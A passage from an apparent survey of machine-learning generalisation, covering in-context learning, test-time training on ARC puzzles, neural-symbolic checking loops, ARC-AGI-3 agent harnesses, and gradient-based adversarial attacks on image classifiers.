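*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a problem simple enough to calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y = w · x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A transformer predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The researchers drew M task vectors from a normal distribution, trained the transformer on only those M tasks, then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution.

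Two strategies are possible. A model that has memorised the training tasks can estimate w as a weighted average of them, giving the i-th task a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the pairs seen so far. This gives the lowest possible training loss but works badly on a new task. Ridge regression instead allows any vector:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. It is the best strategy for new tasks.

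The transformer behaved like the memorising strategy with up to about 64 training tasks, and moved towards ridge regression with more. Training the model for longer on the same set of tasks showed where the switch happened. Below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 to 32,768), extra training brought the model closer to memorisation. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. It roughly doubled when the number of dimensions doubled, which is slow compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible tasks.

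The model could handle new tasks only because it failed to minimise its training loss. Kamb and Ganguli made a similar point about diffusion models, which would produce only copies of their training images if they learned their objective perfectly.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same switch in several kinds of task, including drawing balls from urns. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the switch comes largely from the training tasks, whose statistics approach those of the full distribution as their number grows, and is not specific to transformers. The general solution can be temporary. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, models below the threshold first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives similar behaviour for a simple model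 of documents, where the general solution lasts longer when the tasks are more diverse.

The new tasks in the original experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they were similar to tasks the model had already seen. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on tasks from outside the training distribution. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and each model was trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above about 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction. With noisy data, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

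In ten dimensions, these angles cover nearly all directions. About 94% of directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, and about 99% lie within 135 degrees. The models generalised to tasks as far as 60 degrees from any in training, but only after training had covered nearly the whole space. The number of training tasks also mattered, because models trained on too few memorised them, even when the tasks pointed in all directions.

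How this carries over to language is unclear. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

### Test-time training

If a prompt is not enough, software can train the model further on the examples it contains. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, did this for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using Llama models that they had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles. For each new puzzle, the procedure runs as follows:

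1. The software turns the solved examples into practice tasks by leaving one out at a time. From examples A, B and C, it makes a task that shows A and B and asks for the output of C, and likewise for the other two. It also varies the order of the examples.
2. It adds transformed copies of these tasks by rotating or flipping the grids or swapping colours, up to a total of 250 training items.
3. It trains the model on these items for a few steps using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 64 has about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.
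4. The updated model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The software reverses each transformation and takes a vote, first among the answers from each kind of transformation and then among the winners. The two most popular grids become the two permitted attempts.
5. The software discards the correction and starts again from the original model for the next puzzle.

The researchers removed one part at a time to see what each contributed, testing a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 puzzles. The paper reports the main scores as percentages, but they match its other figures only if they are read as numbers of puzzles.

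| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full procedure | 29 |
| No transformed copies | 13 |
| Single examples instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| One shared correction for all puzzles | 22 |
| No training on the outputs of the examples shown | 26 |

The transformed copies mattered most. They contain knowledge that the designers supplied, namely that a rotated or recoloured puzzle still has a consistent rule.

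On all 400 public puzzles, the procedure raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. Combined with another team's model and a system that writes programs, it reached about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. Those puzzles may be harder, or Llama's pretraining data may have included the public ones. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) used fully private puzzles, so such a leak cannot explain its results. Voting over transformed copies multiplied accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training raised it by a further factor of about three.

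The method also helped with language, where no such transformations were available. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, Akyürek and colleagues gave the model ten examples per task. Accuracy rose from 50.5% with in-context learning alone to 57.8%. The largest gains came on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions. The researchers suspect that weight updates do little for tasks that need step-by-step calculation.

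### Small networks trained on the puzzles

By 2025, some researchers had dropped the language model. ARC Prize (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20%. It starts each puzzle with random weights and learns only from that puzzle, by looking for the most compact description of it. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) reports a score of 60.4% for VARC, which treats the grids as images.

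It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the networks' design. TRM grew out of an earlier network, HRM, whose designers stressed its two-level structure. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as HRM, and that repeatedly revising answers made a large difference.

VARC adapts to each test puzzle separately, while the original version of TRM trains on the solved examples from all the test puzzles at once, so what it learns from one puzzle can help with another. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a small transformer also trained on all the puzzles together, reports that its score fell from 44% to 20% when it trained on each puzzle alone. Training on them together is not cheating, because the outputs to be predicted stay hidden, but a user with a single new problem would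 not have the other puzzles.

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) compares VARC and TRM under the same conditions, adapting each network to each puzzle separately and using no externally generated puzzles. It varies how much training each network receives before and during the test.

| Network | Best score without pretraining | Best score with pretraining |
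|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Training the networks on about 20 times as many items during the test improved the score in all 20 comparisons, with a median gain of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. More pretraining did not always help. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The longer training is also slow, taking about half an hour per puzzle for VARC on a powerful graphics processor. Still, when each network was trained only on the examples from the puzzle it had to solve and transformed copies of them, about a third of the puzzles were solved.

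Large language models have since beaten these scores, and the small networks are now of interest mainly because they need so little data. Training on a single problem has also been used elsewhere, and *Agentic-TTT* (2026) credits it with part of the success of TTT-Discover and AlphaProof, two systems for open scientific and mathematical problems. The paper also notes that earlier work on language models had not settled when a model should adapt, which method it should use, or whether an existing adaptation would be enough.

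### Meta-learning for compositionality

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems, called episodes, to improve its ability to learn. Lake and Baroni (2023) used it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* to teach a small transformer to combine new words with familiar ones.

One of their tests was SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In the "add jump" version, the word "jump" appears only on its own in the training data, but the test uses it in commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A person who knows the other words has no trouble with this, but a standard transformer got 99.3% of the test commands wrong.

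Lake and Baroni used the same type of network but changed the meanings of the words from one episode to the next. Each episode included a few translated commands, and the network had to infer from them what the words meant in that episode. Memorising a fixed meaning for "jump" didn't help, so the network learned to infer a word's meaning and use it in larger commands. The error rate fell to 0.2%. The weights stay fixed during the test, so this is a form of in-context learning, and the researchers deliberately chose the training tasks for it.

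They also compared the method with people. In an invented language, "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles, because "fep" repeats the preceding word's output three times. Twenty-five people studied 14 such instructions and then interpreted ten new ones, 80.7% of them correctly. A transformer trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, averaged 82.4% when its answers were sampled and made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. The two averages are close partly by design, because the training data included typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them. The more important result is that the network could follow a grammar it had never seen.

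The main objection, which Lake and Baroni raise themselves, is that the network generalises only to episodes like those it was trained on. Its error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than any in training, and it also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. Training on episodes that changed the meanings of words had prepared it for new words but not for longer or more complex sentences. It did better on the invented language, where it got 77.8% of longer outputs right, which suggests that different episodes might have prepared it for SCAN's longer outputs too. A developer who uses this method therefore has to anticipate what kinds of new input the model will meet.

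### Feature distortion in fine-tuning

Adapting a model's weights to one set of examples can make it worse on others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a new classification task. Linear probing trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. Fine-tuning trains all the layers.

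A model with two inputs shows how fine-tuning can go wrong. Let the right answer be x₁ + x₂, and let the model compute v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and only the last layer's weight v still has to be learned, starting from 0. In all the new training examples, x₂ is 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Fine-tuning with very small steps raises v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. But b₂ never changes, because x₂ is 0 in every example. The model now computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is perfect on the training examples and wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

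The same pattern appeared in real networks. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on ordinary test images and on ten shifted test sets, such as satellite images from other continents or sketches of objects.

| Method | Ordinary test | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The combination in the last row works because the last layer is already nearly right when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning changes the features little. Stopping fine-tuning early was less effective, reaching only 61.3% even when the researchers used the shifted tests to choose when to stop.

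Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests, and the other two closely replicated the original data. Fine-tuning can also be better when the pretrained features are poor, since changing them then does less damage. The models were image classifiers from 2022, and the effect sizes may not carry over to current language models. Test-time training limits the danger by discarding its update after each task, but the drop on logical expressions shows that even a temporary update can do harm.

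### Unrepresentative examples

In-context learning does not change a model's weights, but the examples in the prompt can still mislead it. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this in models that take both images and text (*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, CVPR 2025). Without examples, the models did well on everyday objects but no better than chance on most medical and molecular images. A linear probe trained on the features of CLIP, an image-text model, classified skin lesions with 84% accuracy, compared with 22% for CLIP without that training. The features held the necessary information, so perception alone did not explain the failures. The models had not learned which features went with which medical terms.

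A few examples in the prompt supplied some of these links. In a simplified test, adding eight examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on chest X-rays from 45% to 84%, and Gemini's on skin lesions from 53% to 76%. Examples did not consistently improve accuracy on molecules, where a few pictures probably cannot show what makes a compound active.

The researchers then drew the examples from a different distribution than the test images. Examples from another domain, such as another hospital or style of picture, helped almost as much as examples from the test images' own domain. Changing the proportion of each category usually lowered performance. On CT scans, GPT-4 scored 54% with four examples from each of the two categories and 44.5% with one from the first and seven from the second. On chest X-rays, however, some unbalanced sets did slightly better than the balanced one.

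The worst result came when all examples of one category were from one domain and all examples of the other were from a second, so that a model could use the domain as a shortcut. The test reversed this pairing. On coloured digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 90% with no examples to 49% with two, then recovered to 80% with eight. On a set of photographs and drawings, it fell from 85% to 73% with two examples but reached 97% with eight. The additional examples followed the same misleading pattern, so the recovery presumably drew on what GPT-4 already knew about the categories. A model would have less of this knowledge to use with an unfamiliar category.

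## Neural networks combined with reasoning modules

Misleading examples can teach a network the wrong rule, and neither in-context learning nor a weight update includes a step that tests the rule. Many systems add this step with a reasoning module, such as a Python interpreter, a planner or a proof checker, which sits outside the network and searches, executes or checks by explicit rules. The network proposes an answer, the module executes or checks it, and the software returns any error to the network so it can try again.

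*Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* gives a short trace of this loop on an ARC puzzle. A language model wrote a function to transform the grid, and a line of test code compared the function's output with a solved example. When the two did not match, the model proposed that the rule involved gravity and rewrote the function, which then passed the test.

Training frequency, which lay behind GPT-4's cipher errors, still affects which programs the network proposes, but not how reliably an interpreter runs them.

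### Proposals and false acceptances

If 5% of a network's proposals are right and the tries are independent, the chance that 50 tries include a right one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a perfect checker filters its proposals, a network that is nearly always wrong can be part of a system that is usually right. An imperfect checker lets some errors through. Suppose 500 of 10,000 proposals are right, and the checker accepts all of them but also 2% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 190 of the 9,500 wrong proposals, so only about 72% of accepted answers are right.

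An unfamiliar problem lowers the share of right proposals, and this makes accepted answers less reliable even if the checker is no worse than before:

| Right proposals | Chance that 50 tries include a right one | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 72% |
| 1% | 39% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 20% |

The middle column also depends on the tries being independent, since extra tries don't help with problems the network always gets wrong. Error messages can help with these problems, because a revision that addresses a specific mistake may succeed where another blind guess would fail.

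### Programs, planners and proofs

Systems divide the work between network and module in several ways, and a successful check means something different in each.

| Arrangement | Network's part | Module's part | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program synthesis | writes a program | runs it on the examples | the program fits those examples |
| Solver called as a tool | translates the problem into formal terms | solves the formal problem | the solution is right for the problem as translated |
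| Proof checker | writes a formal proof | checks every step | the formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Symbolic search guided by a network | suggests where to search | derives the steps | every derived step is valid |

LLM+P, for example, calls a solver as a tool. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes how it translates a written description of a starting state and a goal into a formal planning problem, then runs a classical planner. A person must supply the list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. If the network mistranslates the goal, the planner can return a valid plan for the wrong goal.

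AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University presented in 2024, used a neural network to guide symbolic search. Its deduction engine derived every fact it could from the premises of a geometry problem. If these facts did not include the conclusion, the network, a language model, added a point or line to the diagram and the engine ran again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 14 for the engine alone. The network could not introduce a false step into a proof, because only the engine made deductions. However, the system needed problems to be written in a specialised formal language.

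In the same year, Kambhampati and colleagues' *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposed a general version of the loop. A language model suggests plans, and external critics examine them. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it, while others judge style. The software combines their objections into a new prompt. A plan that passes meets the hard requirements, as far as the critics can tell, but the model may never suggest one.

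With feedback from a plan checker, the model's success rate on a block-stacking task rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but it reached only about 10% on a version that disguised the names of the objects and actions. The checker was equally reliable on both versions, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan in the unfamiliar vocabulary.

Both systems are now dated, and the strongest current case for checking comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson reported in a post that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it. Lean verifies each inference against fixed logical rules, so a proof can be certain even if it is unlike anything in the training data. People still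 have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture.

### Programs for unfamiliar puzzles and games

ARC puzzles come with a few examples instead of a formal statement, so program synthesis suits them better than proof. Frieder describes the *No Silver Bullets* entry to ARC Prize 2026, in which several agents work on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in separate workspaces. Each agent writes and tests programs that turn input grids into output grids. A refiner then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers.

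The games of ARC-AGI-3 provide no examples, so agents have to produce their own evidence. An agent forms a hypothesis about the rules and tests it with a short batch of actions. It keeps confirmed rules, failed hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available if a long game outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Recording failed hypotheses should also keep the agent from wasting actions on them again.

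The entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for the puzzles. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than any single component. Much of the work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto the competition's hardware. At the usual 16 bits each, the parameters would need 352 gigabytes. The entry removed some of the model's expert subnetworks, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and used further training to limit the damage. It also sped up text generation with a small model that drafted tokens ahead of the large one. One selected submission in each track used weights trained by reinforcement learning. These steps were not symbolic, but they determined how many proposals the agents could make and test in the time allowed.

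Schema goes further and requires a program for the entire game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, divide the task into two problems. The first, state grounding, is to turn a grid of colour numbers into objects, variables and relations. The second, mechanism discovery, is to find out how an action changes them and to write the rule as executable code. The agent tests the program against the recorded history of the game, then plans by simulating moves in it. These simulated moves do not count towards the score.

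Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are higher than a single run would achieve, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Someone using the system on a new game would not have the score needed to decide whether to rerun it.

Several other systems test rules against recorded history. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, which requires a proposed rule to reproduce past observations before the agent can use more moves on it. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games at a cost of $654.

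Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot as an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, balancing the program's errors against its complexity. AlexNot contains no neural network, and hand-built pattern-matchers for basic concepts, such as movement and counting, guide the search. The finished program is readable, and the search produces a range of plausible programs instead of a single best guess.

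On its own, AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. This score is more impressive than it sounds because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that NVARC scored 24.0% in 2025, but on a different set of puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of AlexNot's contribution.

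Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot shows that a symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles with very little computation and can complement a network. But the leading entries of 2026, all above 85%, score far higher than either AlexNot alone or its combination with a network.

### Where the loop fails

A program can fit every example and still be wrong. In the invented puzzle from the discussion of ARC-AGI, coloured cells dropped to the bottom of their columns, and digits stood for the colours. A program that sorts each column in ascending order fits both examples and gives the right answer to the test, because the zeros for empty cells move to the top. But if a column had a 5 above a 4, the cells would fall in that order, while the program would swap them, because its shortcut depends on how the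 colours are numbered.

More examples rule out more wrong programs only if the examples differ in the relevant way. The sorting program would pass any number of examples in which each column contains a single colour. ARC puzzles usually have two to six examples. Preferring simple programs helps rule out those that merely list the right output for each example, which is why one of Rodionov's experiments prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules. This preference does not always help, since sorting is about as simple as the correct rule.

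Programs that model games have the same weakness. Rodionov points out that a program that reproduces every recorded observation may still be wrong about states the agent has not visited. A match proves only that the program is consistent with the past, though a mismatch does prove that something needs revision. The recorded moves play the same role here as the training data in the argument about inputs outside the support. Insisting on an exact match can also make an agent spend effort on visual details that don't affect the game.

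The network still has to turn an unfamiliar situation into symbols. If it misses a mug in a picture of coffee mugs, for example, a program that counts the listed mugs perfectly will still give the wrong total. Geometry problems and planning tasks used to avoid this difficulty because people supplied the formal vocabulary. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent has to decide which cells form an object and which properties matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on these games depends on perception rather than planning, in which case better search would not help much.

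For many tasks, such as deciding whether a summary is fair or whether a treatment plan suits a patient, no program can check the answer. A second language model can judge it instead, but may make the same errors as the first if both learned from similar data. In the arithmetic above, the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers at random, whereas a judge that has learned the same errors would accept the wrong answers the first model tends to give.

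### Explicit modules or larger networks

Wang and colleagues make a general case for systems that use resources outside the model. They define a parameter coverage ceiling, the limit of what any practical adjustment of a model's weights can achieve. Some inputs lie beyond this ceiling because they need information that is neither in the model nor derivable from the data available at deployment, such as a private document. Others need exact computation that no feasible set of weights can perform, such as long multiplication. A system that can look things up, run tools or pass a question to a person can handle some of these inputs.

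The argument about information is hard to dispute, but the argument about computation is weaker because its empirical support comes from *Faith and Fate*, whose results predate reasoning models. Wang and colleagues also cite theoretical limits on what networks can compute, but these limits concern networks of fixed depth, and a reasoning model can spread a calculation over thousands of tokens. Whether it does so reliably is an empirical question, and the answer has changed a good deal since 2023. Wang and colleagues describe their formal result, that adding resources extends what a system can do, as tautological by design.

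Wang and colleagues call a system "agentic" only if it diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between several responses, can act outside the model, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. A system that looks up documents for every question does not qualify, since it neither chooses between responses nor checks the result.

They answer seven objections. They repeat their point about missing information in response to the claim that larger models will solve the problem. They answer the complaint that the loop is slow by saying it only needs to run when the system detects an unfamiliar input. This works only if detection is fairly reliable, and neither likelihoods nor stated confidence has made it so thus far. They concede in part that tools introduce new failures, because a search can return the wrong document and errors can compound over many steps. However, a person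 can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, while a fluent false answer gives no sign of what went wrong. They also withdraw an earlier claim that agentic methods include everything that training can do.

These arguments establish that a system needs some outside resources, but not that designers have to build explicit symbols into it. The ARC-AGI-3 results for one model under different harnesses bear on that second question. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that a single agent with 50 lines of instructions could replace the researchers' earlier team of six specialised agents, which had needed 1,821 lines of prompts and a separate engine for checking rules against what had already happened. Jeremy Berman, a developer, gave models even less: a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game. His results appear in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026),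 an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The table shows scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings for keeping and summarising reasoning | 38.3% |
| Berman's coding environment | 73.7% |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
| Schema, with reruns | 95.4% |

OpenAI's settings added no symbolic module, so comparing Schema with the official harness overstates the program's contribution. Some of the gain comes from memory. Much of the rest appears to come from the ability to write and run code, although the runs also differed in reasoning effort, and designers could adjust their systems to the public games.

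Rodionov tested the parts separately by comparing four versions of the agent, all of which could run Python. The first had to keep a written description of the game, and the second had to maintain an executable model as well. The third also received prompts to simplify its model. The fourth had to make its model reproduce the recorded observations exactly and received programs for checking this. Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

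The version with exact checks came first in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources. Requiring an executable model without those checks did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that did this scored lower at both levels of effort than the agent with only a written description. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing what the agent was required to do. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with the written description completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with checks scored higher still and also succeeded at a lower level of effort. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may have included them.

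The puzzles show a similar trend. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* reports that Berman's earlier system evolved Python functions, and that he later replaced these with English instructions. With the language model Grok-4, the English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Another developer's program-writing system scored slightly lower, at 77.1% and 26.0%. English instructions can describe rules that are awkward to code, but they are not executed exactly, as code is.

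Symbolica (2026), a company that sells a framework for agents that run code, compared its agents with ordinary written reasoning on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles:

| Model | Written reasoning | Code-running agents | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | 21.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 10.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | 6.3 | 30% |

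In each case, the agents removed between a quarter and a third of the remaining failures. On these figures, running code helped the strongest model about as much as the weakest, relative to the number of failures each had left. The gain in points shrinks as the models improve largely because stronger models have fewer failures to fix.

Supporters of scaling can point to GPT-6 Astra, which invented symbols for the games, in the form of compact rules and shorthand, without any reasoning module requiring it to.

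Berman's run with Claude Opus 5 suggests how the two positions may be reconciled. The model wrote 269 programs with about 12,700 lines of code, including a parser for all 25 public games, a search function for 23 and a working simulator for nine, although his prompt asked for none of these tools. It scored 96.2% for a total of $540, partly because a function, once written, can run thousands of times without further reasoning. 凤凰网 compares this with the model's official 30.2%, but that score comes from the hidden games, so the difference does not measure the effect of the coding environment alone. The model decided which tools each game required, and an ordinary interpreter ran them. This is good evidence for giving a network access to exact execution, but weaker evidence for having people design its symbols in advance.

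## Adversarial inputs: computing the worst case

Shift tests and benchmarks such as ARC-AGI measure average performance on inputs that people sampled or designed. An adversarial test estimates the worst-case loss W(S) over a set S of allowed inputs by searching S for the input on which the model does worst. Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers because a program can change an image slightly without changing its correct label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that altering a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record can change how a network classifies it. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way to cause an error.

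Random testing is a poor way to find adversarial inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Someone attacking a malware detector, for instance, only wants to make a harmful program look harmless.

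An attacker altering an image is usually limited to a maximum distance ε between the original image x and the altered image x′. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, they have only partial knowledge or access, such as the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how any defence works, as cryptographers do. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find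 it by subtraction.

With the threat model settled, the attacker's problem is

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where L is the loss, f the model, y the correct label and D the chosen distance. This is the worst case W(S) for a small neighbourhood around one image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

Real attackers have little reason to restrict themselves to tiny pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues accept this, but argue that a model fooled by such changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. A model that withstands them may still be vulnerable to a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

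### Gradient attacks

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjust the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss.

A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, and together they add 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 · 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the total when the signs match. With n inputs the ratio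 is √n, so it grows with image resolution.

Suppose the model chooses between two classes by the sign of the output, and an image correctly scores 0.5. Changes aligned against the weights lower the score to −0.5, so the model misclassifies the image. Random changes of the same size would have to produce a shift of 50 standard deviations to do the same, which practically never happens. A tester who added random noise to this image would measure 100% accuracy, although the worst-case accuracy is zero.

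Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Networks trained on digits with random noise did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

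Deep networks are not linear, so the best direction for an attack changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore takes several smaller steps:

1. The software starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. It computes the gradient there and moves each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
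3. If a pixel value is now more than ε from the original, the software sets it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and can then restart from other random points and keep the worst result.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks and tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under 20 steps. The three attacks differed only in how well they searched for changes that cause errors, so each of these three accuracies is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

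More searching might have lowered the figure further. For a handful of images, the researchers ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, but the experiment does not rule out rare, isolated inputs with a far higher loss.

### Linearity and non-robust features

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like the linear model above. Designers favour nearly linear components because such components make networks easier to train. The one-step attack treats the network as linear, so its success supports this explanation.

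Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, examined the regions between images and their adversarial versions. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The finding does rule out exact linearity between the two images, but a function can bend many times and still rise steadily overall, which may be enough for the attack to work.

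Linearity also does not explain why networks respond to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns help to predict the label. They call a predictive feature non-robust if a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards the use of any predictive feature, whether or not people would notice it.

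To test this, they took a training image, such as a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, such as a cat. They then labelled the image "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. The table gives the new network's accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

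| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

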